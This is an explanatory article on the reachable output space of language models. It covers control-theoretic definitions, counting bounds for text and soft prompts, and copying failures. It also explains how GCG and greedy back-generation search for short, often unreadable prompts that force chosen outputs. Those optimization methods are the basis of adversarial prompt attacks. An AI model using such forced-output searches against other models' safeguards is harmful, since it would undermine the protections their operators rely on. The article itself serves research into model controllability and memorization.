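# How much of a language model's output space optimized prompts can reach

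## What does it mean for a prompt to reach an output?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a text, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, and a program can write whole documents by repeatedly picking a piece and appending it. The text that a person supplies at the start is the prompt. People usually write prompts by hand, but an optimization algorithm can also find them by adjusting the input until the model makes a chosen output, called the target, likely. Inputs found this way may not look like anything a person would write. The share of a model's conceivable outputs that they can reach depends heavily on the definition of "reach", a word researchers use for several different things.

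### From tokens to text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary's size, V, is in the tens of thousands. The model looks up each input token in a table to get a vector of numbers called the token's embedding, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer lets the token positions exchange information through a mechanism called self-attention and then transforms each position separately. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations.

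After the last layer the model turns the activation at the final position into V scores, one per token, and a function called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_V))

The next-token distribution determines the probability of a longer string. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, that probability is the probability of the first token given the input, multiplied by the probability of the second given the input and the first, and so on to the end.

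The program around the model needs a decoding rule to turn the model's probability distributions into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Before sampling, many systems divide the scores by a number called the temperature, and a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

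Pretraining first sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all these computations. Developers adjust them to maximize the summed log-probability of each token in a very large body of text, given the tokens before it. A model gets the best possible score by giving each continuation a probability equal to how often it follows that context in the text. Since people wrote most of the text, pretraining pushes the model toward the human distribution, the distribution over continuations in human writing. But it fits the model only to contexts that occur in the training text. If an optimizer can find other inputs that make arbitrary outputs likely, that casts doubt on some people's conclusion that an imitator of humans will stay within the range of human behavior.

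### Where an optimizer can act

Editing a model's parameters also changes its outputs, but then the question concerns a different model. With the parameters frozen, an optimizer can still intervene in three places.

An optimizer can choose the tokens of a text prompt, which can be any sequence from the vocabulary, readable or not. Anyone who can type into a model can use such a prompt. The search is difficult because tokens are discrete, so the optimizer can't move a small step from "cat" in the direction that would help.

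An optimizer can choose input vectors instead of tokens from the vocabulary. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes a soft prompt as m vectors, each as wide as a token embedding, that the optimizer places before the embeddings of the ordinary input. Because the vectors are continuous, gradient descent can tune them directly. The embeddings of any m-token text prompt are themselves a soft prompt of m vectors, so soft prompts reach at least everything that text prompts of the same length reach. The converse need not hold, because a soft prompt may have no exact equivalent in text. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) defines a projection back to text that replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, but the vector and that embedding are generally different inputs.

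The usual way to alter a model's activations is activation steering, which adds a vector to them at some layer while the model runs. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes an early version from 2019 that used a recurrent network, a type common before transformers became dominant. Subramani and colleagues added a vector to the network's hidden state at every time step and tuned it to maximize the log-probability of one chosen sentence. They then had the network generate text from only a start marker.

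A user of a commercial chatbot typically controls only the text, so results about vectors and activations do not automatically apply. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under assumptions about the architecture and how training begins, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt can produce. The possible prompts are countable, so they reach only countably many points in the continuous space of activations. The theorems rule out only exact matches, however. Two different activations can easily have the same most probable next token, so a steered model may still write something that a text prompt could have elicited.

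### The model as a controlled system

The most widely used definitions come from *What's the Magic Word?* by Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), who borrowed them from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to drive a system, such as an aircraft or a power plant, to a desired state. A system has a state, a control input, a transition rule that produces the next state from the current one, and a readout, the part of the state that an observer cares about.

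Bhargava and colleagues treat a language model as a control system whose state is the entire token sequence so far. At each time step, the control input is either a token, which the system appends to the sequence, or nothing, in which case the model generates the next token itself. The readout is the last r tokens. The state grows at every step, which is unusual in control theory. The controller and the system also take turns adding to it, whereas in most engineered systems both act at once.

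Part of the input usually lies outside the optimizer's control, for instance a question that the prompt must accompany. This is the imposed text, x₀. The prompt u can go before or after it. Bhargava and colleagues treat the order as a design choice and mostly study prompts that come first. They also assume greedy decoding, which makes the system deterministic, so that each input has exactly one output. They then define:

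- **Reachable output.** A string y of r tokens is reachable from x₀ if some control input takes the system from x₀ to a state whose last r tokens are y.
- **Reachable set.** R(x₀) contains every string reachable from x₀, and Rᵏ(x₀) contains those reachable with a prompt of at most k tokens.
- **Output controllability.** A model has this property if, for every imposed text x₀, the reachable set contains all token strings of every length.
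- **k-ε controllability.** Take a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), each an imposed text with a target. A model is k-ε controllable on the dataset if, for a pair drawn from it, the probability that y lies outside Rᵏ(x₀) is at most ε.

The definition so far lets the controller write y into the sequence itself, in which case the readout would return y. Every string would then be reachable in every model, even one with random parameters. Bhargava and colleagues prevent this by fixing when the output is read. With a prompt of k tokens and an imposed text of |x₀| tokens, they read the output at time T = k + |x₀| + r, so the model must generate all of the last r tokens. A prompt may still contain the target and induce the model to copy it, because the model then generates the output. The timing rule does not cover a model that reasons for a while before it answers, which would need a later readout, and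 they leave that case to future work.

Output controllability is a strict condition, since it fails if even one string cannot be reached under one imposed text. The k-ε version can be tested. A search that finds a working prompt proves that the target is reachable, but a working prompt may exist even if the search fails. Experiments therefore give a lower bound on the reachable set and an upper bound on the true failure rate. A value of ε is also hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. In the headline experiment of Bhargava and colleagues, prompts of up to ten tokens missed fewer than 3% of targets, but every target was a single token, the actual next token in a Wikipedia passage.

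Other papers define the system differently. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats layers as time steps, with a steering vector as the control input at each layer. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) works with whole dialogue turns, and its output is a measured attribute of the reply, such as length or a formality score. Its estimate of the reachable set includes an attribute value only if that value occurs with probability at least p when inputs are drawn at random from a chosen distribution. This is a useful measure of what ordinary prompting achieves, but it would exclude a value that only one rare, optimized prompt can produce.

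### Four strengths of "reach"

Greedy decoding is one way to settle what counts as success. There are at least four, and they come apart.

A prompt could be said to reach an output if the output has nonzero probability after that prompt. The exponential in the softmax formula is always positive, so every token, and therefore every string, has positive probability after every input. Any prompt then reaches everything, even in an untrained model, which makes this definition uninformative. Some sampling rules set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, but those rules are part of the decoder.

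Under a *probability threshold* θ, a prompt reaches a target if the target has probability at least θ given the prompt and the imposed text. This definition suits models that sample, because θ sets a minimum for how often the target appears on average. At θ = 0.01, that is once per hundred samples.

Under the greedy definition, a prompt reaches a target output if each token of the target is the most probable one at its step. Bhargava and colleagues use this definition, which needs no arbitrary cutoff but can overstate how likely the target is under sampling. If a target has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9 at its step, greedy decoding always produces it, while sampling produces it about once in 38,000 tries (0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027).

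If θ is above one half, the threshold sense implies the greedy one. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, none of which is greater than one. If the product exceeds one half, each of those probabilities does too, so each token is the most likely one at its position. For smaller θ, neither sense implies the other.

The target can also be a whole probability distribution, for example a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. This is harder than controlling the greedy output, because all V probabilities have to be right at once, instead of one token's score exceeding the rest. Text prompts can't match most distributions exactly, since there are only countably many prompts and a continuum of distributions, so any practical version needs a tolerance. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post that accompanies the work of Bhargava and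 colleagues, asks whether a prompt can reduce the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, to zero. The post describes the paper's results as concerning only the most likely next token. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), still lists control of the whole distribution as an open question.

### A three-token example

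A model small enough to write down shows how the senses separate. Its vocabulary is a, b and c, and its next-token distribution depends only on the last token it has read:

| Last token read | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Suppose there is no imposed text, the prompt is one token, and the targets are the nine two-token strings. After the prompt a, the model generates b with probability 0.90 and then c with probability 0.45, so the target bc has probability 0.405. But greedy decoding never produces bc, because after b the most probable next token is always a (0.50, against 0.45 for c). Longer prompts don't change this, since the next-token probabilities depend only on the last token.

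The string cc is the opposite case. Greedy decoding produces it from the prompt c, but its probability after that prompt is only 0.36 × 0.36, about 0.13. The best prompt for it, b, gives 0.162. The most likely string after the prompt c is ab, at 0.288. Greedy decoding does not produce ab because it picks the most likely first token without looking ahead.

| Target | Highest probability over all prompts | At least θ = 0.4? | Greedy output of some prompt? |
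|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.45 (prompt b) | yes | yes (prompt b) |
| bc | 0.405 (prompt a) | yes | no |
| cc | 0.162 (prompt b) | no | yes (prompt c) |
| aa | 0.025 (prompt b) | no | no |

All nine strings have nonzero probability after every prompt. Three of them pass the threshold of 0.4 (ab, ba and bc), and three are greedy outputs (ab, ba and cc). On a dataset of the nine targets, six lie outside the greedy reachable set, so the model is k-ε controllable only for ε of at least 6/9 (about 0.67), however large k is. If imposed text ending in b follows the prompt, the prompt has no influence, and the reachable set for two-token outputs shrinks to ab.

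Which outputs are reachable also depends on where the optimizer acts. A soft prompt could change the probabilities of the first output token, but it is outside the model's context by the second, so it cannot make bc the greedy output either. An optimizer that adjusts activations at every step could do so by making c slightly more probable than a after b.

Distributions are the hardest target here. Text prompts can produce only three next-token distributions, the rows of the first table. The prompt c comes close to giving each token a probability of one third, at 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, but if the target is a 90% probability for token a, the closest any text prompt gets is 50%.

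## How many outputs can a prompt of a given length reach at most?

Greedy decoding gives each input exactly one output, so a model can't produce more distinct outputs than it has inputs. This limit applies to every prompt search, whatever the model or optimizer.

### Counting text prompts

Fix the imposed text. There are V^k prompts of exactly k tokens, so greedy decoding can turn them into at most V^k different outputs of n tokens. Since there are V^n strings of that length, the share within reach is at most

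V^k / V^n = V^(k−n)

Allowing prompts shorter than k as well changes almost nothing. With V = 50,000 it raises the number of prompts by 0.002%.

The limit for sampling is a little higher. After a given prompt, the probabilities of all n-token strings add up to one, so at most 1/θ strings can have probability θ or more. All prompts of k tokens together therefore reach at most V^k/θ strings at that threshold. The table gives this limit for V = 50,000 and ten-token prompts, of which there are about 10^47.

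| Output length | Number of strings | Largest share reachable, greedy | Largest share reachable, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | no limit | no limit |
| 10 tokens | 9.8 × 10^46 | no limit | no limit |
| 11 tokens | 4.9 × 10^51 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 20 tokens | 9.5 × 10^93 | 1 in 10^47 | 1 in 10^45 |

Prompts of up to 10 tokens can reach at most about a 10^−47 fraction of all 20-token strings. On a dataset of those strings, a model can therefore be k-ε controllable with k = 10 only if ε is at least about 1 − 10^−47.

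The number of ten-token prompts doesn't limit how many one-token targets can be reached, because the prompts outnumber the targets by about 2 × 10^42 to one. Counting therefore could not have predicted the result of Bhargava and colleagues' main experiment, in which short prompts missed fewer than 3% of one-token targets. But having more prompts than targets doesn't guarantee that every target can be reached. In the three-token model from the previous section, greedy decoding reaches only three of the nine two-token strings, even with unlimited prompts.

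*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves a version of this bound for prompts whose length is at most a fraction c of the answer's length. It measures success by the loss, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a loss of at most α means a probability of at least e^(−α). Even when c is only slightly below one, every sufficiently large answer length includes some answer that these prompts cannot reach. With c = 0.5 and a required probability of 1%, the threshold length is ten tokens. The threshold depends on c, α and the vocabulary size but not on the model, so adding parameters or improving training cannot change it.

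The bound limits the number of reachable strings, but not their length. A prompt of a few tokens can make a model recite a long text it has memorized, and greedy decoding will continue from any prompt for thousands of tokens.

### Counting only likely text

Most of the 10^94 strings in the last row of the table are gibberish, so a fairer question is how much plausible text a short prompt could select. The estimate below is a rough calculation, not a published result.

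Suppose human text carries h bits of information per token on average. Then about 2^(hn) strings of n tokens account for nearly all the probability that the human distribution gives to strings of that length. A prompt token can be any of V choices, so k prompt tokens carry k·log2(V) bits. Setting the two equal gives the longest text that the prompts could index in full:

n = k·log2(V) / h

With V = 50,000, each prompt token carries 15.6 bits, so for k = 10 and h = 3 bits per token, n is about 52 tokens. The value of h is an assumption, and n is sensitive to it. At 2 bits per token n would be 78 tokens, and at 4 bits it would be 39.

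The formula also assumes that the model is a perfect decompressor, so that every prompt produces a different output and every output is likely text. Language models aren't trained to do this, and most prompts presumably produce duplicates or nonsense. So 52 tokens is an upper limit on how much plausible text ten prompt tokens could produce in general, and a search could fall far short of it.

Most of this capacity comes from unreadable prompts. If the prompt had to be likely text itself, it would carry only h bits per token, the same as the output, so ten prompt tokens could specify only about ten output tokens.

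### Copying as a baseline

The most obvious prompt for a target string is the string itself plus an instruction to repeat it. If a model copied perfectly, a prompt a few tokens longer than the target would reach any string short enough for the prompt and the output to fit in the context window together. Optimization would then not make any more of these strings reachable.

For arbitrary strings, a model that copied its prompt perfectly would also be close to the best that counting allows. At most one string in 50,000 has a greedy prompt one token shorter than itself, and at most one in 2.5 billion has a prompt two tokens shorter. Only a small minority of strings, such as likely text, can have much shorter prompts. We therefore learn little about the reachable set from experiments with prompts longer than their targets, and the informative searches look for shorter ones.

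Real models don't copy perfectly. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy deliberately repetitive strings made up of two symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long. All three models failed on a substantial fraction, and accuracy often fell well below 50% as the strings grew longer. In another test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000, then flipped some tokens at random. The models copied less accurately when fewer tokens were flipped and the repetition was therefore more exact.

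Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can copy text. It can track its position and fetch the token at the matching position in the source, or it can find an earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and write whatever came next there. The second method goes wrong when the same few tokens occur in many places. In a small transformer that they trained to copy, the attention patterns showed a mixture of the two. They also prove that two layers with a standard positional encoding, which carries information about token order, are enough to copy binary strings by position, up to a length that depends on the size of the parameters. They conclude that training, rather than the network's capacity, steers models away from copying by position, which is the reliable method.

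The clearest evidence that the counting limit does not explain these failures comes from *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which found that frontier models copy random letters almost flawlessly but often overrun or stop early on long runs of a single letter. When Qwen3.5 models were asked to copy 300 identical characters, one reply was too long, one was too short and one was empty. Only 7,800 strings consist of one lowercase letter repeated up to 300 times, so selecting one takes 13 bits, less than a single prompt token can carry. The prompts were long enough to specify the target, but the models lost track of when to stop.

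For one class of transformers, Guo and colleagues prove that this must happen. In these models, position affects only the attention scores, through a term that stops changing beyond some distance. After enough identical tokens, adding one more no longer changes the next-token probabilities because of rounding, so a model that correctly continues the run will never end it. Most current models use a different positional encoding, so the proof is only an analogy for their failures.

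For any chosen length, the researchers also construct a two-layer transformer that copies every string up to that length and then stops. Its width grows more slowly than the logarithm of the length. They trained a small model built on the same principle, with four attention heads that track distance modulo 5, 7, 11 and 13. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, it copied strings of up to 5,000 letters almost perfectly. On random and moderately repetitive strings, its accuracy collapsed just past length 5,005, the product of the four numbers, where the position codes start to repeat.

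A failed copy also rules out only the one prompt, and a different instruction or an optimized prompt might succeed.

### Dividing soft prompts into regions

Counting prompts does not by itself bound the number of outputs that soft prompts can reach, because there are infinitely many vectors. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound by limiting the size of the vectors and how finely the model can distinguish them.

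One can divide the space of the last layer's activations at the final position into regions according to which next token is most probable. In a two-dimensional slice of this space for Qwen-2 0.5B, a small open model, the prompt "The quick brown fox" lands in the region for "jumps" and "https://" lands in the region for "www".

The same idea works for whole prompts. Greedy decoding turns each soft prompt of m vectors, with entries within r of zero, into one string of n tokens. The prompts that lead to the same string form a region, and together the regions fill the space of bounded prompts. Some strings have large regions and others may have none. When n grows by one token, each region splits into up to V pieces. The total volume stays the same, so the average volume per possible string becomes V times smaller.

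Finite precision then sets a smallest useful size. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and Meyer and colleagues assume that the model can't distinguish two inputs in the same small cube of side ε. They call a string accessible if its region contains a ball of diameter ε. A bounded prompt of m vectors, each d numbers wide, can take at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m)

distinguishable values, and this is also the maximum number of accessible strings. Comparing it with V^n shows that some strings become inaccessible once n exceeds C·m, where

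C = d·ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln(V)

This is the same counting argument as for text prompts, except that each position can take many more values. The accessible length grows at most linearly with the number of vectors, and past the threshold, each additional token divides the accessible share of strings by V. The bound also holds for text prompts, but V^k is a far tighter bound for them.

For Pythia 160M, an open research model, Meyer and colleagues report d = 768, V = 50,304 and r = 63.62, with ε = 2^(−10). These values give C ≈ 835 tokens per vector. A simple storage count gives a similar figure. If each of the 768 entries is a 16-bit number, the vector holds 12,288 bits, enough to index all strings of about 787 tokens.

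*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), an earlier paper by the same four authors, used a similar argument for one soft prompt that has to work for several inputs. The outputs for all the inputs together must fit into what the prompt can encode, so each additional input leaves less room for the others.

Meyer and colleagues also write that if a string is inaccessible under greedy decoding, no stochastic decoding strategy can produce it with probability above 50%. They give beam search and top-K sampling as examples. This is correct for sampling, by the earlier argument about thresholds above one half. It still holds for top-K sampling, which draws only from the K most probable tokens, because those tokens keep the same order of probability.

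Ordinary beam search, by contrast, is deterministic. It keeps several partial strings at once and returns the most probable complete string it finds. In the three-token model, a beam search that keeps three candidates always returns ab after the prompt c, although ab has a probability of only 0.288 and greedy decoding returns cc. If c were the only prompt allowed, ab would therefore be reachable with beam search but not with greedy decoding. The plain count still applies, since beam search also turns each prompt into one output.

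### Testing the linear bound

To test the bound, Meyer and colleagues froze eleven small models and optimized soft prompts of one to five vectors for 3,000 steps to make the models write given strings. They counted a success only if greedy decoding reproduced the target exactly. For each number of vectors, the success rate stayed high up to some target length and then dropped sharply. The length at which half the targets succeeded grew almost exactly linearly with the number of vectors. The prompts could reproduce longer targets when these were passages from old books rather than random tokens, which is expected if book text carries fewer bits per token.

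The predicted slope was well above the measured one. The table gives the ratio between them for book passages, first for the simple bound above and then for a refined version. The refined bound replaces the ball with a box fitted to the model's activations and accounts for some tokens having far larger regions than others. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, one token's region takes up about 81% of the box.

| Model | Simple bound ÷ measured | Refined bound ÷ measured |
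|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia 1B | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 11.5 | 8.8 |

The paper's abstract describes the bound as tight to within a factor of ten across architectures. The simple bound is that tight only for the Pythia models, and two models exceed a factor of ten even after the refinement. The refined figures also depend on the extra assumption that region sizes at successive tokens are independent.

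Still, a formula with no fitted parameters that comes within a factor of about 5 to 20 is informative. Some of the gap may exist because the optimizer missed prompts that work. The radius r is a weaker part of the formula, because the researchers estimated it from last-layer activations of random text and not from the vectors they optimized. This matters little in practice because the bound depends on the logarithm of r, and doubling r would raise the bound for Pythia 160M by about 6%.

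### Prompts of any length

The linear bound grows with the prompt, so it doesn't rule out reaching outputs of a given length with a long enough prompt. Meyer and colleagues argue that every transformer also has a fixed length beyond which almost all strings are inaccessible, whatever the prompt. They represent a prompt of m vectors as a distribution that gives each vector weight 1/m, and make the stronger assumption that the model can't distinguish two prompts whose distributions are close. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much weight one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

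Under this assumption, any single token stops mattering once the prompt is long enough, which is hard to accept. For example, a prompt of 100,000 tokens might contain a one-token password and end with a request to state it. Changing the password changes only 1/100,000 of the total token weight, but a model that can find the password will answer differently.

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not trivial and offer a replacement they consider much weaker. It requires only that the model be insensitive to duplicating or deleting some small fraction of the prompt's tokens, which they regard as trivially true for 0.001% of them. But 0.001% is one token in 100,000, so the password example applies here too. The replacement also comes close to assuming the conclusion. A model that copies correctly must distinguish a string from the same string with one token deleted, so the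 assumption already implies that copying fails beyond some length.

Even if the assumption holds, the threshold is too large to matter. With the constants for Pythia 160M, the formula gives a number of tokens more than 4,000 digits long. For text prompts, the context window gives a much lower limit without any assumption about precision. If the prompt and the output must share a window of 8,192 tokens, an output of 4,097 tokens leaves room for at most 4,095 prompt tokens, so there are too few prompts to reach every string of that length.

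Meyer and colleagues present their copying experiments as an illustration of the any-length limit. They fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and fell abruptly past a length that differed from model to model. This drop matches the prediction, but it occurred at lengths within the models' context windows, and the predicted threshold is thousands of orders of magnitude longer. Models trained only on strings of up to 50 tokens may instead have learned a copying method that fails on longer ones.

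The results on positional encoding support that reading. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column number, based on line breaks, so that every copied token sits in the same column as its source. A one-layer model with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, perfectly copied strings made from two distinct symbols at more than 1,000 times that length.

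## What have searches over text prompts reached?

Counting gives an upper limit on how many outputs prompts can reach, but it doesn't show which ones. To find out which outputs a particular model can produce, researchers choose a target and run an algorithm that searches for a prompt to produce it. Bhargava and colleagues did this in 2023 with thousands of single-token targets. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues used whole sentences as targets and looked for the shortest prompt that produced each one.

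### How a search works

Suppose the imposed text is "She poured the tea into the" and the target is the token "piano". Without a prompt, the model's most probable next token might be "cup", with "piano" ranked thousands of places lower. The algorithm has to find a few tokens, not necessarily meaningful ones, that move "piano" to the top when placed before the text.

To find the best one-token prompt, the algorithm puts each of the V tokens in the vocabulary in front of the sentence, runs the model, and records the probability of "piano". This takes V runs, which is feasible. Testing every two-token prompt would take V² runs, more than four billion for a vocabulary of 65,536. Bhargava and colleagues instead keep the best single token, try every token in front of it, and repeat the process to add a third. This method, which they call greedy back-generation, takes only V runs per added token,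 but it can miss good prompts because the best pair may not contain the best single token.

For prompts of four tokens or more, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) worked better. GCG starts with a random prompt of fixed length and improves it by replacing tokens. It computes how the target's probability would change if each prompt token's embedding moved slightly, and uses this gradient to shortlist replacements for each position. The shortlist is only a guess, because the gradient is reliable for small changes to an embedding and replacing a token usually makes a large one. GCG therefore builds several hundred variants of the prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist, runs the model on all of them, and continues from the one that gives the target the highest probability.

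For each target output, Bhargava and colleagues tried prompts of one, two and three tokens with back-generation, then prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens with GCG, stopping at the first prompt that worked. On Falcon-7b, a search that failed at every length tried about 300,000 prompts and took roughly 11 to 20 minutes on one data-center GPU. The search tries every possible prompt only at a length of one token. There are about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, so a failed search leaves nearly all of them untried.

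The scoring rule can also make the search pass over prompts that would have succeeded. The algorithm ranks prompts by the target's probability, but a prompt succeeds only if the target is the most probable token. If the target is "piano", the algorithm ranks a prompt that gives "piano" 40% and "cup" 45%, which fails, above one that gives "piano" 30% and "cup" 25%, which succeeds. In the published pseudocode, the algorithm tests only the final prompt of each run, so it can miss a working one-token prompt even in the first round. The reported success rates are therefore somewhat lower than the same amount of computation could have achieved.

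### Single-token targets

Bhargava and colleagues tested Llama-7b and two Falcon models, with 7 and 40 billion parameters. They always put the prompt before the imposed text, a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used three sets of targets: the token that came next in the article, the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, and tokens drawn with equal probability from the whole vocabulary.

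| Target | Model | Cases | Reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% |
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% |
| Any token, drawn evenly | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% |

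The true next token is the easiest target because models are pretrained to predict it. A model often ranks this token at or near the top before any prompt is added, so a 97% success rate on this set is possible even if prompts can barely steer the model.

The other two sets are better tests. The 1,875 cases with likely tokens come from only 25 passages, and the 750 cases for Falcon-40b come from ten, with 75 targets per passage. If one passage is hard to influence, many of its targets will fail together, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent cases. The differences between models are also small. Falcon-40b's 3% failure rate on true next tokens comes from 15 failures, and the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. The table doesn't show that the larger Falcon model is easier or harder to control than the smaller one.

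The evenly drawn targets come closest to measuring the share of the output space that prompts can reach. The 75 most likely tokens make up about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary, so nearly all of the 616 evenly drawn targets were tokens to which the model gave low probability. The search reached 46% of these targets. Scaled up to the whole vocabulary, this means that prompts of at most ten tokens can make around 30,000 tokens the model's top choice for a typical passage.

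Bhargava and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts and failed to reach over half of these targets. They call those targets unreachable, but the experiment doesn't show that, because nobody knows how many a better search or a longer prompt would have reached.

### Does the model's own ranking predict success?

Among the targets they reached, Bhargava and colleagues found little sign that less likely tokens need longer prompts. In the evenly drawn set, successful prompts of every length were spread across all ranks, and prompts of four tokens or fewer moved some of the least likely tokens to the top. In the sets with true next tokens and likely tokens, the target's loss before prompting also predicted prompt length poorly. The only clear pattern was that targets with a high initial probability never needed a long prompt.

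Unlikely tokens are still much harder to reach as a group. Falcon-7b's success rate was 89% for the likely tokens and 46% for the evenly drawn ones. The two findings are compatible because only successful searches have a prompt length to plot. If the search fails on most low-ranked tokens but easily reaches a minority, the plot will show only that minority, and rank will seem irrelevant. Separating the two effects requires the success rate at each rank as well as the length of the successful prompts.

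A plausible reason for the weak link is that the initial ranking depends only on the imposed text, which the prompt can override. "Piano" is an unlikely word after a sentence about tea but the natural next word in many other contexts, and a prompt might move the model into one of them. A token that almost never occurs in the training text may have no such context. The experiment did not test this explanation.

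Longer prompts reached more targets. When Bhargava and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the failure rate against the maximum prompt length, the points lay roughly on a straight line, so each additional token removed a similar fraction of the remaining failures. If this trend continued past ten tokens, the longest length they tested, long enough prompts would reach almost every target. If some targets are impossible to reach, the failure rate would instead level off above zero. The researchers ask whether the pattern holds beyond the range they studied.

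The model families are also hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Llama's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and Falcon's has 65,536, so the 75 most likely tokens are a larger share of Llama's options, and Llama has fewer possible ten-token prompts. All of these rates come from three models from 2023, and a different tokenizer, size or training method could raise or lower them.

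The experiment also covers only one-token outputs, and its success rates can't simply be multiplied to estimate success on longer ones. The search found a separate prompt for each target token, but producing a five-token string takes a single prompt that makes the right token most probable at all five steps, even as each generated token joins the input and changes the next prediction. A prompt that works well for the first token may fail for the second. Bhargava and colleagues left multi-token outputs to later work.

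### Prompts shorter than their targets

Schwarzschild and colleagues did search for prompts that produce whole strings. They wanted a practical definition of memorization, for use in disputes over copyrighted training data. Because a prompt can simply contain its target, the existence of a working prompt proves little about what the model has stored. They therefore measure the *adversarial compression ratio*:

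ratio = (tokens in the target) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it)

"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" measures the ratio of a string's length to the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly under greedy decoding. A string from the training data counts as memorized if its ratio is above one, because the information missing from the prompt must come from the model's parameters.

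Finding the shortest prompt requires a search over lengths as well as tokens. One procedure starts with five random tokens and runs GCG. If the prompt works, the procedure runs GCG again with one token fewer. If it fails, the procedure adds five tokens and allows more optimization steps. It repeats this until it settles on a length. For models under 7 billion parameters, the procedure took a few minutes on one workstation GPU when a short prompt existed, and up to about ten hours when one did not.

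Schwarzschild and colleagues found a four-token prompt, "urgesTOBE quote!", for the 12-token string "To be or not to be, that is the question," a ratio of 3 output tokens per prompt token. For another passage of 26 tokens, the best prompt they found had 45 tokens, a ratio of 0.58. That prompt is probably far from the shortest. A prompt containing the passage and a brief request to repeat it would need only about 30 tokens, if the model followed the request. The search starts from random tokens and is unlikely to find such a prompt. The prompts it finds therefore give an upper limit on the shortest possible length, and the reported ratios are lower limits on the highest possible ratios.

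Most of the tests used Pythia models, which are useful here because their training data, a collection called the Pile, is public. The researchers tried several kinds of string:

- **Famous quotes.** The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a prompt shorter than the quote for 47% of them, with an average ratio of 1.17.
- **Paraphrased quotes.** The researchers had ChatGPT reword 100 famous quotes. The share fell to 11%, and the average ratio to 0.68.
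- **Wikipedia sentences from the training data.** Some had shorter prompts, typically formulaic sentences that appear in many places online, such as a description of a historic apartment building in Indianapolis.
- **News sentences from November 2023.** These came from the Associated Press and were published after the models' training. The search never found a prompt shorter than the sentence.
- **Random tokens.** For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, the search again never found a shorter prompt.

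The researchers included the random strings to rule out that an optimizer can always find a short prompt. A counting argument had already ruled this out, since the expected number of these 100 strings with a shorter prompt is at most 0.002 for any model. The result therefore confirms that the procedure works as intended, but it is not evidence about Pythia.

The news sentences are more informative because the counting argument doesn't rule out short prompts for them. By the earlier estimate of the information in ordinary text, a model that used its prompt tokens efficiently could produce most ordinary sentences from prompts a fifth of their length. GCG found no prompt that short for any of the news sentences on Pythia, even though they resembled the model's training data. Either such prompts don't exist, or GCG can't find them.

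To check whether GCG caused the differences between kinds of string, the researchers swapped its gradient-based shortlist of token replacements for random ones. Random search did slightly worse overall, but the pattern across kinds of string was the same. This makes it unlikely that gradients help more with famous quotes than with news. The two methods could still share a weakness, since both change one token at a time and keep whichever variant scores best.

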